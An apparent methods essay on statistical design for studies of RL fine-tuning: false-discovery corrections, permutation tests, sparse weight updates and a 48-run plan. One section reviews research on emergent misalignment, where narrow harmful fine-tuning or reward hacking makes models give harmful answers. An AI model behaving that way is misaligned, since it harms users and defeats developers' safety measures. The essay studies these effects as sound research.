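Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a threshold of (i/m) × q, where q is the share of false positives the team will accept among the results it declares significant. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. In their example, a trial of a heart-attack treatment compared 15 outcomes. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. With q at 5%, the fourth passes because its threshold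 is 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013, and no larger p-value passes. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 would have excluded the fourth result, which was a reduction in deaths.

The gain is larger when many features change. If 100 of 16,000 features pass, the p-value threshold for the hundredth is about 0.0003. With three runs per arm, meeting that threshold still requires a difference of about 12 standard errors.

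Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but tests of different features are seldom independent. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method that allows for correlation. It gives each feature an artificial copy with the same correlations but no link to the outcome, and selects features that predict the outcome clearly better than their copies do. From the 512 most active features in a small Pythia model, it selected 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, at a false discovery rate of 10%. This rate is an average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of the 129 could be false, although Enkhbayar treats 10% as the maximum. The method may also have missed weak signals among the other 383 features.

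The samples in that study were 4,096 sentences, all processed by one model. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) likewise applied a Bonferroni correction to 98,304 neurons, with texts as the samples. Such tests can support claims about one trained model, but using them to support a claim about a training choice would be pseudoreplication. Correcting for the number of features does not make up for having too few runs.

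### A permutation test on the largest difference

A permutation test can handle correlated features if it keeps each run's results together:

1. Average each feature over all the prompts, so that each run has one list of 16,000 numbers.
2. Calculate a t-statistic for every feature and record the largest, ignoring signs.
3. Shuffle the arm labels among the runs, keeping each run's list whole, and record the largest t-statistic again.
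4. Repeat this for every possible assignment of labels.
5. For each feature, find the share of assignments, including the real one, whose largest t-statistic is at least as big as that feature's real one. This share is its corrected p-value.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain scans, explains that recording the largest value works because a set of tests contains a false positive only if its largest statistic passes the threshold. Keeping the lists whole preserves the correlations between features. However, the test assumes that the runs would be interchangeable if the factor had no effect, so a difference in noise between the arms can also produce a significant result.

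Brain researchers have used this approach for decades, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction. The review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that successive scans of one person are correlated, so researchers who want to make claims about a population shuffle labels across subjects rather than scans. Here, training runs correspond to subjects and prompts to scans. Shuffling labels across prompts would only test whether these six models differ, which is true of any six separately trained models.

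The lower limit on a single measure's p-value applies here too, so with three runs per arm no feature can reach significance, however large its change. With four runs per arm, a feature can reach significance only if the real labels give the largest statistic of all 35 ways to split the eight runs into two equal groups. If 16,000 unaffected features are independent, at least one of them will, more often than not, have a t-statistic above 18 in at least one of the other 34 splits. A real effect would have to exceed that, which requires a difference between the arms of about 13 standard deviations.

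Running a permutation test on each feature and then applying the Bonferroni correction takes even more runs. With 16,000 features, a p-value must fall below 0.05/16,000, which is impossible with fewer than 11 runs per arm.

### Borrowing variance from other features

Many of those huge t-statistics come from features whose values happen to be similar across the runs in each arm. Three runs per arm give a poor estimate of the variance, and among 16,000 features some estimates will be far too small.

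Geneticists had the same problem with microarrays, which measure thousands of genes in a handful of samples. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, developed a widely used solution. It pulls each gene's variance towards a value typical of all the genes:

s̃² = (d₀s₀² + d·s²)/(d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance and d is its degrees of freedom, which is 4 for two arms of three runs. The typical variance is s₀², and d₀ is its weight, measured in degrees of freedom. Both are estimated from the data. If the observed variances differ no more than chance would produce, d₀ is infinite and every gene gets the same variance. The more the true variances differ, the smaller d₀ is and the closer each gene's estimate stays to its own s². The moderated t-statistic uses s̃² in place of s² and has d₀ + d degrees of freedom.

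Suppose a dictionary has s₀² = 0.25 and d₀ = 4. Feature A's variance becomes (4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.01)/8 = 0.13.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Drift without the bonus | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Drift with the bonus | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Own variance, s² | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ordinary t | 12.2 (p = 0.0003) | 4.9 (p = 0.008) |
| Moderated variance, s̃² | 0.13 | 0.625 |
| Moderated t | 3.4 (p = 0.009) | 6.2 (p = 0.0003) |

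The ordinary test ranks A first because A's runs agree so closely, but the moderated test ranks B first because it allows for some of that agreement being luck.

Smyth shows the same effect in zebrafish with a mutation in the gene BMP2, using four microarrays. One gene had an ordinary t-statistic of 39, much larger in magnitude than the −24 and −20 for the two copies of BMP2 on the array. Moderation reduced the 39 to 12 and moved both copies of BMP2 to the top of the ranking. The average benefit can be small, though. In simulations with 15,000 genes and d and d₀ both equal to 4, the moderated statistic ranked a changed gene above an unchanged one 75.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary statistic.

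Moderation matters more for very strict thresholds. With d₀ = 4, it lowers the Bonferroni threshold for 16,000 features from about 37 standard errors to about 11. But it only steadies the variance estimate and adds no new runs, so if the runs with the bonus happened to have lucky seeds, the estimated difference between the arms is as wrong as before.

The method also assumes that results are roughly bell-shaped and that true variances scatter around one typical value. A dictionary may violate the second assumption, because features that rarely fire usually vary less than common ones. Moderating variances separately within groups of features that fire at similar rates would probably help. A few extremely variable features can also distort d₀ for all the others. *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes* (2016) addresses this problem for genes. Published uses of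 moderated variance on language-model features are hard to find, perhaps because so few studies train replicates.

### Selecting on some seeds and estimating on others

Suppose the team picks the 24 most changed of 16,000 features and reports their average change, measuring each feature in the direction it moved. With three runs per arm and no real effects, that average would still be about 2.8 standard deviations. In new runs, the average change in those same directions would be about zero. Selection also tends to exaggerate real effects, because a feature is more likely to make the list if chance increased its measured change.

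In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large this bias can be. They chose responsive points in brain scans using all the data, then split the data to test whether activity at those points revealed which task a person was doing. Accuracy was above 90%, even when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the points using separate data, accuracy on the task fell to chance (50%). Accuracy in identifying the kind of object the person was viewing fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but smaller than it had seemed. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind.

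An RL study needs to select features using some training seeds and test them on others. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features using 7,063 prompts, partly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and measured the effects of changing them on 1,755 other prompts. Splitting by prompt was right for their question about fixed models. In a study of training, a quirk of one seed would appear in both sets of prompts, so this split would not expose it.

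With six runs per arm, a team could use two runs from each arm to choose ten features, then test those features on the other four. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests requires a t-statistic of about 4.3, whereas testing all 16,000 features on all six runs requires about 9.3. If all features are equally noisy, an effect of five standard deviations would pass both stages about 90% of the time, but would pass the single large test a little under half the time. The first stage may miss smaller effects because it uses only two runs per arm.

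With only three runs per arm, the team can select features using two runs from each arm and estimate their effects on the third, then repeat this until each run has been held out once and average the three estimates. This removes most of the bias, but the average describes the selection procedure, not one fixed list of features. The three estimates also share runs, so an ordinary t-test on them would be invalid.

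Another option is to select features by a criterion unrelated to the difference between arms, such as their average activity over all the runs. This doesn't require setting aside any runs, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that such a criterion is not always independent of the test.

Du and colleagues highlighted the 24 most changed of 12,288 features in one GRPO run, so the changes they show for those features are probably somewhat inflated. Their REINFORCE run provides a partial check. Its lists of top features overlapped with the GRPO lists much more for weakened features (Jaccard index 0.61) than for strengthened ones (0.28). If the lists were equally long, they shared about 76% and 44% of their features, respectively. Any single list of strengthened features therefore needs checking on new seeds, although the change of algorithm may explain some of the disagreement.

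### Features that appear in only some runs

If each run has its own dictionary, some features will have no counterpart in the others. Recording a missing feature as zero is wrong because the model may represent the same information with other features. Counting the dictionaries that contain each feature can also mislead. If 1,000 features each have an even chance of appearing in any dictionary, about 16 will appear in all three treatment runs and none of the three control runs by chance, and they will look like features that the reward created.

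*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations and found that most features recurred either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The share of stable features depends on the dictionary's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, but almost none were when 256 could be. Statistics from a single dictionary ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, so a team can drop many unreliable features before comparing the arms.

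A shared dictionary gives every feature a value in every run, so the team no longer has to match features between runs, but it still has to run all 16,000 tests. The permutation test remains simple if the dictionary was trained without the arm labels. A crosscoder with one arm on each side uses those labels in training, so the team would have to retrain it for every shuffle. This includes the dedicated-feature crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken.

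Comparing subspaces instead of individual features reduces the number of tests. A subspace here is the set of directions that a group of features can produce in combination, and it can recur across runs even when the individual features don't. The team could measure the distance between the subspaces of each pair of runs, then test whether runs from different arms are further apart than runs from the same arm. Six runs give 15 distances, but each run contributes to five of them, so the team still has to shuffle the arm labels of whole runs, and three runs per arm are still too few.

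The result would also be less specific, because it would show that a region of activation space had changed but not which feature had. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would each capture about 60% of the other, so overlap between runs means little unless it is well above 60%.

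## Two attributions re-examined: sparse weight updates and the misalignment direction

Later experiments cast doubt on researchers' explanations of two well-known internal changes. In one case, RL left most of a model's stored weights exactly as they were, which researchers first attributed to the training data. In the other, models that had learned bad behaviour from different datasets seemed to share one internal direction for it, which suggested that the choice of dataset hardly mattered.

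### Most weights stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten public models before and after RL or preference training. This training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% the same. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly every matrix of the model rather than confined to some layers.

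The team mainly attributes the sparse updates to RL training on answers close to those the model already produces. A model that already gives an answer a high probability needs little adjustment to learn from it. Several comparisons fit this explanation. Supervised training on a Qwen model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in a Llama model that had first been trained on similar data, but less than 8% in two models that had not. The KL penalty seemed to matter little, since GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

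Mukherjee and colleagues varied one factor at a time and used public checkpoints for several comparisons. They acknowledge both limitations and say that the sparsity may come from interactions among several factors. They examined the penalty, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update), earlier supervised training, the number of steps and the source of the data, but not the learning rate or the precision of the stored numbers. Their results suggest that such settings matter, because their DPO runs left only 63.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% in the public DPO model that started from the same checkpoint.

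In another experiment, the team retrained models while freezing every weight that had not changed in the first run. With PRIME, an online RL algorithm, the retrained model matched the one from the first run on 90.5% of its weights. That figure includes the frozen weights, which match automatically. If they made up 77% of the model, as in the public PRIME model, then only about 59% of the weights that were free to change ended up the same.

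The rule for counting a weight as unchanged also affects the results. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference of up to 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this rule misses real changes in very small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although the number format can store more than a hundred values in between. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training, and found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged.

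Results for two public models show how much the method of counting unchanged weights can matter. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 0.00001 rule and reported that 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR and 70.3% of those in DeepCoder were unchanged. Zhu and colleagues reported 53.8% and 45.5% for the same models. The two analyses may also have differed in other ways, but the gap of about 24 points is far larger than the one-point difference that Mukherjee and colleagues found for the KL penalty.

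### How rounding hides small updates

Language models commonly store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format. BF16 can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. An update changes a stored weight w only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between its current value and the next one, which takes a change of roughly |w|/256.

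For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004. Most teams train with an algorithm called Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a single step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. (The gradient gives the direction to move a weight and how strongly the objective responds.) At a learning rate of 0.000003, the weight has to move in the same direction for about 13 steps before its stored value changes, and at 0.000001, for about 39 steps. At 0.00005, the rate used for supervised training in the study by Shi and colleagues, one step is enough.

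In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tested this explanation on five models with up to seven billion parameters, using GRPO without a KL penalty and four seeds. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values did not change from one step to the next. The explanation fits the sizes of the weights. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step can change only weights smaller than about 0.0008, and about 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger.

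The team also varied the learning rate and found that higher rates changed more weights. The start of each run provided another test, because the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights fell from near 100% to its lowest point at about step 20. It then rose somewhat while the learning rate stayed constant, which the team attributes to Adam's running averages settling. Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate and found that most of the sparsity disappeared.

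*AuroraRL* (2026) provides separate evidence from models with four and eight billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the share of weights that changed at each step quickly fell below 1% and stayed there for 800 steps.

These per-step figures measure something different from the comparisons between the start and end of training. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of each weight in FP32, a 32-bit format, and round it to BF16 only when the model runs. Small steps then add up in the FP32 copy until the BF16 value changes. A program that stores the weights only in BF16 loses every step too small to change the BF16 value, however many there are. Two runs with the same learning rate and "16-bit training" label can therefore end with very different numbers of changed weights.

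Weight changes also tend to recur in the same places. If a random 1% of weights changed at each step, only about 72% would be the same after 32 steps, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 97% were. Rounding could explain this too, since small weights cross their rounding thresholds easily and a weight near a threshold can move back and forth across it.

Researchers can easily overlook numerical precision as a cause because they rarely think of it as part of the training recipe. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity mostly or entirely disappears in FP32. Zhu and colleagues cite it too, and add that task performance did not improve. The extra changed weights therefore don't mean that the model learned more.

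Low learning rates combined with rounding are the best-supported explanation for why so many stored weights stay exactly the same, but this doesn't rule out a role for the data. Miahi and Belilovsky trained on answers up to 32 steps old, and more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step. This is a weak test of the data's role because a model changes little in 32 steps, so its old answers still resemble its new ones. A stronger test would use another model's answers at the same learning rate.

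Data could matter by affecting how consistently each weight's gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign keeps changing, Adam's average of the gradient stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. Answers from a different model might push many weights steadily in one direction, so they cross their thresholds sooner.

### Whether the pretrained weights steer the changes

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the sparsity more visible, but they also try to explain where the changes occur. In their account, each RL step can change the model's output probabilities only slightly. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the step away from the model's principal weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix. Finally, rounding to BF16 hides the smallest changes.

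The first part of this account is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues set the explicit penalty to zero in most of their runs, and they argue that clipping and learning from the model's own answers are enough to keep each step small. Their argument is compatible with the finding that removing the penalty barely affected sparsity. Testing the argument would require varying the clipping limits or the age of the answers, because varying β tests only the explicit penalty.

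To test the role of the pretrained structure, the team rotated some of the attention weights in two layers of a Qwen model and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. These changes left the model's outputs exactly the same. The team then trained the altered model and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the level expected by chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

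This intervention is well controlled because the reward, data and starting behaviour were the same. It shows that the arrangement of the pretrained weights helps determine which positions change. But rotation also changes the size of each weight, and therefore its rounding threshold, so the rounding explanation predicts lower overlap too. Measuring the size of each change in FP32, rather than counting which stored values changed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

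The same problem affects another of the team's tests, in which training only the principal half of the weights slowed learning much more than training only the other half. Principal weights tend to be large, so they also have higher rounding thresholds. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than expected by chance, and that much of the remaining overlap between changed and principal weights came from weights that were also small.

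Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a theory that links the data to the gradients. For each weight i, they define

F_i = average of (∂ log π(y|x)/∂w_i)²

where the average is over prompts and over answers sampled from the model. F_i, called the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to that weight. They prove that the average gradient is at most √F_i multiplied by a quantity that depends on the training method. For RL, that quantity is the typical spread of rewards for answers to the same prompt. For supervised training, it grows as the training answers become less like the model's own, so the limit on the gradients becomes looser.

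In a small Qwen model, 47% of the weights in the top 1% by gradient size were also in the top 1% by Fisher information. Training only the top 0.1% of weights, selected before RL began, achieved 85% of the improvement from training all of them. Each condition had four seeds, and random selections of the same size did much worse. This is good evidence that a tiny part of the model can support most of the learning.

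It does not explain why the other weights keep their stored values in ordinary training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move as far in a step as one with a large gradient. Zhang and colleagues also cite work showing that the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, strongly affects sparsity, so the optimiser is another factor to hold fixed or vary deliberately.

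### Overlapping positions and unrelated directions

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Llama-based model twice with DPO, using different random seeds. Of the weights that changed in one run, about 60% also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They interpret this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because when they compared pairs of RL models, the weight changes were almost orthogonal in every layer.

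| | Mukherjee and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Two seeds of one DPO recipe | Public models from different RL projects |
| Measure | Whether the same weights changed | Whether the changes had similar directions and relative sizes |
| Result | About 60% overlap, against 37% by chance | Cosine similarity near zero |

Both results can be true. If two runs change exactly the same weights but each weight is as likely to rise as to fall, the overlap is 100% and the cosine similarity is about zero. Zhu and colleagues found above-chance overlap among five public models trained from one checkpoint, including DeepScaleR, which was also in one of Wu and colleagues' pairs.

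Wu and colleagues suggest that randomness in RL makes independent runs take different routes. Showing this would require training one recipe with several seeds, because models from different projects may also differ in their data and settings. It would also require calculating the cosine similarities precisely. For a matrix of two million weights, unrelated changes would typically have a similarity within about 0.0007 of zero, so a similarity of 0.02 would be far above chance even though it would look like zero on a chart.

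The chance level of 37% assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights much more likely to change. As an invented example, suppose the smaller half of the weights each have a 66% chance of changing in a run and the larger half each have a 7% chance. Two independent runs would then overlap by about 60%, the figure that Mukherjee and colleagues found, so the overlap need not reflect a special subnetwork. A better baseline would choose random weights of the same sizes as those that changed.

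### A factorial experiment for sparse updates

Four factors could separate the main explanations:

- **Source of the answers:** the model being trained, or a different model.
- **Learning rate:** 0.000001 or 0.00002.
- **Precision:** BF16 throughout, or FP32 throughout.
- **KL penalty:** β = 0 or β = 0.04.

A full factorial has 16 arms. Every arm could use supervised training on correct answers to the same prompts, so that the objective doesn't change along with the data. The amount of text, the optimiser and the number of steps would also be the same in every arm. In the own-answer arms, the team would collect new answers from the model throughout training.

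The team would count unchanged weights twice, once in the precision in which the model trained and once after rounding both the starting and final weights to BF16, so that every arm has the same measure. Without the second count, an apparent effect of precision could come entirely from how the team counted.

The explanations imply different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Data close to the model's own answers | Own answers leave many more weights unchanged at both learning rates, and in the strict version even in FP32 |
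| Rounding of small steps | The low learning rate leaves many weights unchanged in BF16 but almost none in FP32, and the source of the answers matters little |
| Small steps steered by the pretrained weights | Learning rate and precision affect the count, but the largest changes in FP32 still avoid the principal weights |
| Explicit KL penalty | Runs with β = 0.04 leave more weights unchanged in otherwise identical arms |

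More than one explanation could be right. For example, the data might matter only at the low learning rate, because at the high rate almost every weight crosses its threshold whatever the answers are. An experiment that varies one factor at a time would then detect the effect of the data only if its baseline used the low rate.

Miahi and Belilovsky found non-zero gradients for almost every weight, which is evidence against the strict version of the data explanation. The main open question is how much the source of the answers matters when the learning rate is the same.

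Few seeds may be enough. The two DPO runs by Mukherjee and colleagues each left 63.3% of the weights unchanged, so the total seems very stable even though the positions of those weights differ. Two runs are too few to measure the variation between seeds, but the team could estimate it by training one run in each of the 16 arms and a second run in four of them. With one run per arm, the standard error of the interaction between learning rate and precision is σ, the standard deviation between seeds. Even if σ were 2 points, effects of tens of points would be obvious. Halving the design to eight arms would alias this interaction with the one between data source and penalty, which is acceptable only if the team is confident that the data source and penalty interaction is small.

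Using the same learning rate at both precisions might make the BF16 arms learn less. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models with weights updated directly in BF16 need a higher learning rate than models with FP32 copies, because rounding discards part of each update. The team should report performance in every arm and could add two arms, each using the best learning rate for its precision.

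Repeating the own-answer arms with GRPO would show whether the results carry over to RL, which also learns from wrong answers. Those runs would need a smaller value for the higher learning rate, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005. This limit explains why RL and sparse updates so often occur together. Almost all successful RL runs use learning rates at which rounding hides most steps, so observing more such runs can't separate the effect of RL from that of the learning rate.

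### A misalignment direction that seemed universal

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually measure it by using another model to grade the answers and counting those that are both harmful and coherent.

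To find a misalignment direction, researchers subtract the model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found very similar directions in models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the models had converged on a shared representation. If that were true in general, a developer could find the direction once and use it to detect or reduce misalignment from many sources.

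Li and colleagues noticed that three datasets common in this research, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all consist of requests for advice. They therefore added datasets in other formats, including insecure code. They also changed the format of some datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into functions that return it. The table gives cosine similarities, averaged across layers, for models based on Olmo and Qwen.

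| Base model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

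Medical advice and its code version have nearly the same content, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of format. Changing the format alone reduced the similarity to 0.46. Reformatting also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average across the datasets and models tested. Format is therefore a cause in its own right, which the earlier comparisons could not reveal because they hardly varied it.

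Measurement error could account for some of the low similarities. A model that rarely misbehaves provides few misaligned answers from which to estimate a direction, and noise in either estimate pulls the similarity towards zero. Suppose two independent estimates of the insecure-code direction had a similarity of 0.25, and two of the medical direction had 0.9. A true similarity of 0.8 between the two directions would then be measured as 0.8 × √(0.25 × 0.9), or about 0.38. That is well above −0.04, so noise would have to be severe to explain the whole difference. Repeating each estimate on separate prompts would show whether it is.

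Li and colleagues also tested removing one model's misalignment direction from another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. A safety measure based on the wrong direction could therefore make misalignment worse.

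The increase is strong evidence that not every misalignment direction works for every model. It is weaker evidence about what the insecure-code direction represents, because there was no control that removed random directions of matched size. The main experiments also used only one fine-tuned model for each combination of base model and dataset, so they can't show how much the directions or misalignment rates vary between seeds.

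Li and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 models. This correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result for each model, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. The result still plausibly explains why the advice datasets, which lie close together in activation space, gave similar directions.

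### Shared circuits and a misleading recovery

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the model that produce the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each of the three resulting models, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far copying a head's output into the base model moved the base model's activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If every head were equally likely to rank highly, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001.

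They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the base model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

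The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment in these models, and the random sets make it unlikely that any similar disturbance would have had the same effect. But all three datasets used the advice format, and all three models came from one base model. The result is therefore consistent with Li and colleagues' findings. It also rests on nine test prompts, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. Training a fourth model on insecure code and ranking its heads in the same way would show whether the circuit extends beyond advice.

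An uncontrolled difference in answer length misled another team at first. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so realignment looked fast and lasting.

The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The control had matched only the questions, so the comparison confounded the answers' content with their length. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

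Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights during training. Rao and colleagues also checked for this turn and found it in the first phase but not in the later ones, although the model's behaviour continued to change. A measure that tracks behaviour in one phase of a run may not track it in the next, so a team should check the link again whenever the training data or its order changes.

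### Treating the dataset as a factor

The claim that misalignment has one direction regardless of the dataset is about datasets in general, so its replicates are datasets, just as a claim about base models in general has base models as replicates. Medical, financial and sports advice provide three replicates, but all in the advice format. They can show that the direction is similar across advice topics, but not whether it is similar in other formats.

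A wider experiment could cross the topic of the data with its format, for example by training on medical and financial content written both as advice and as code. It should match answer lengths across conditions and train several seeds in each. Comparing seeds trained on the same dataset would show how much the direction varies by seed alone. If two medical-advice runs had a similarity of only about 0.8, a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice would be almost as high as seed variation allows. If the two runs had a similarity of 0.98, the 0.77 would indicate a real difference between the topics.

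Experiments also need to compare at least two training methods before anyone can extend these results to RL. Li and colleagues, Haseeb and Tahir, and Rao and colleagues all used supervised fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues leave RL to future work. Emergent misalignment can arise in RL. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it followed reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. But a model that learns from its own answers in RL may change differently from one fine-tuned to imitate harmful text.

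To test this, a team could train two groups of models from the same base model, rewarding one through RL for giving harmful advice and training the other to imitate examples of the same kind of advice. The RL group would need a random-reward control. The supervised group would need a control trained on good advice of the same length, and some runs at the RL learning rate. The team could then compare the misalignment directions within and between the two methods, and test whether removing a direction found in one group reduces misalignment in the other.

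## Planning and reporting a study on a limited budget

A team that can afford 48 runs can split them among a pilot, a factorial experiment and a confirmation. This lets the team test several suspected causes and learn how noisy a measure is before choosing it. A single comparison, with 24 runs for each of two rewards, would measure one effect precisely in one base model but would allow neither. In the hypothetical study of the formatting bonus, which illustrates the split, the outcome is the drift of a paragraph-break feature, with a standard deviation between seeds (σ) of about 2.

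### A plan for 48 runs

The team trains the first six runs with the bonus, the same β and the same base model, changing only the seed, and uses them to estimate the noise floor, σ. The 95% interval for σ is wide, from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, but it shows roughly what the study can detect. The team can also use these runs to find which of several candidate measures varies least between seeds. Because all six runs have the same reward, this choice can't bias the later test.

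If the noise turns out to be too high, the team needs a less noisy measure or more runs. Dropping the penalty as a factor won't help, because a factorial design already uses every run to estimate the reward's effect. Before going on, the team writes down the measure, the analysis and a rule for handling failed runs. It will probably need that rule, because if each run has a 5% chance of failing, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of 48 runs will fail.

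The next 36 runs combine two rewards, two values of β and three base models, with three seeds in each of the 12 arms. The table shows the effects they can detect if σ is 2. The last two rows depend on how much the bonus's effect varies across base models.

| Question | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Critical t | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bonus matter on average in these three base models? | 0.67 | 24 | 2.06 | 1.9 |
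| Does it matter in one particular base model? | 1.15 | 24 | 2.06 | 3.4 |
| Does the penalty change its effect? | 1.33 | 24 | 2.06 | 3.9 |
| Does it matter in base models in general, if its effect is the same in all of them? | 0.67 | 2 | 4.30 | 3.8 |
| Does it matter in general, if its effect varies with a standard deviation of 2? | 1.33 | 2 | 4.30 | 7.5 |

Claims about these three base models have 24 degrees of freedom (36 results minus 12 arm averages). The general claim has only two, because it is based on just three numbers, the average effect in each base model.

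Suppose the bonus raises the drift by 4.0, 7.0 and 2.5 in the three base models, an average of 4.5. The 95% interval for the average effect in these three models is 3.1 to 5.9, so the effect in them is well established. The interval for base models in general is −1.2 to 10.2, which includes zero. The three effects differ more than seeds alone would easily explain (p = 0.03), so the team should report each effect as well as the average.

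A team that mainly wants the general claim would do better to use the 36 runs on nine base models, with one run in each of the four combinations for each model. If the effect varies between base models with a standard deviation of 2, the interval would extend about 2.2 on either side of the average, compared with 5.7 for three base models. Many base models are public, so the team wouldn't have to pretrain them. However, it would need a measure that means the same thing in all nine models, which may rule out a single feature from a dictionary.

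The team holds back the last six runs until it has analysed the others. It then trains one run with the bonus and one without on each of the three base models, using new seeds and one value of β, and tests only the main finding. With the noise estimate from the 36 runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of about 2.8. If the true effect is 4.5, the test will detect it about 85% of the time. If the team picked the feature after looking at the 36 runs, only these six can test it fairly.

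The team could instead use all six on a fourth base model, which would lower the critical t for the general claim from 4.30 to 3.18. It has to decide this before the main stage so that a disappointing result can't influence the choice.

### Cheaper runs

The plan takes about 29,000 GPU-hours, based on the earlier figure of 600 GPU-hours per run for a model with seven billion parameters. There are several ways to reduce this total.

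| Saving | What it assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | The effect has the same direction and a similar size in the large model | Train both rewards at full size, with two or three seeds each |
| LoRA | Small added matrices change the measure in the same way as full fine-tuning | Repeat both rewards with full fine-tuning |
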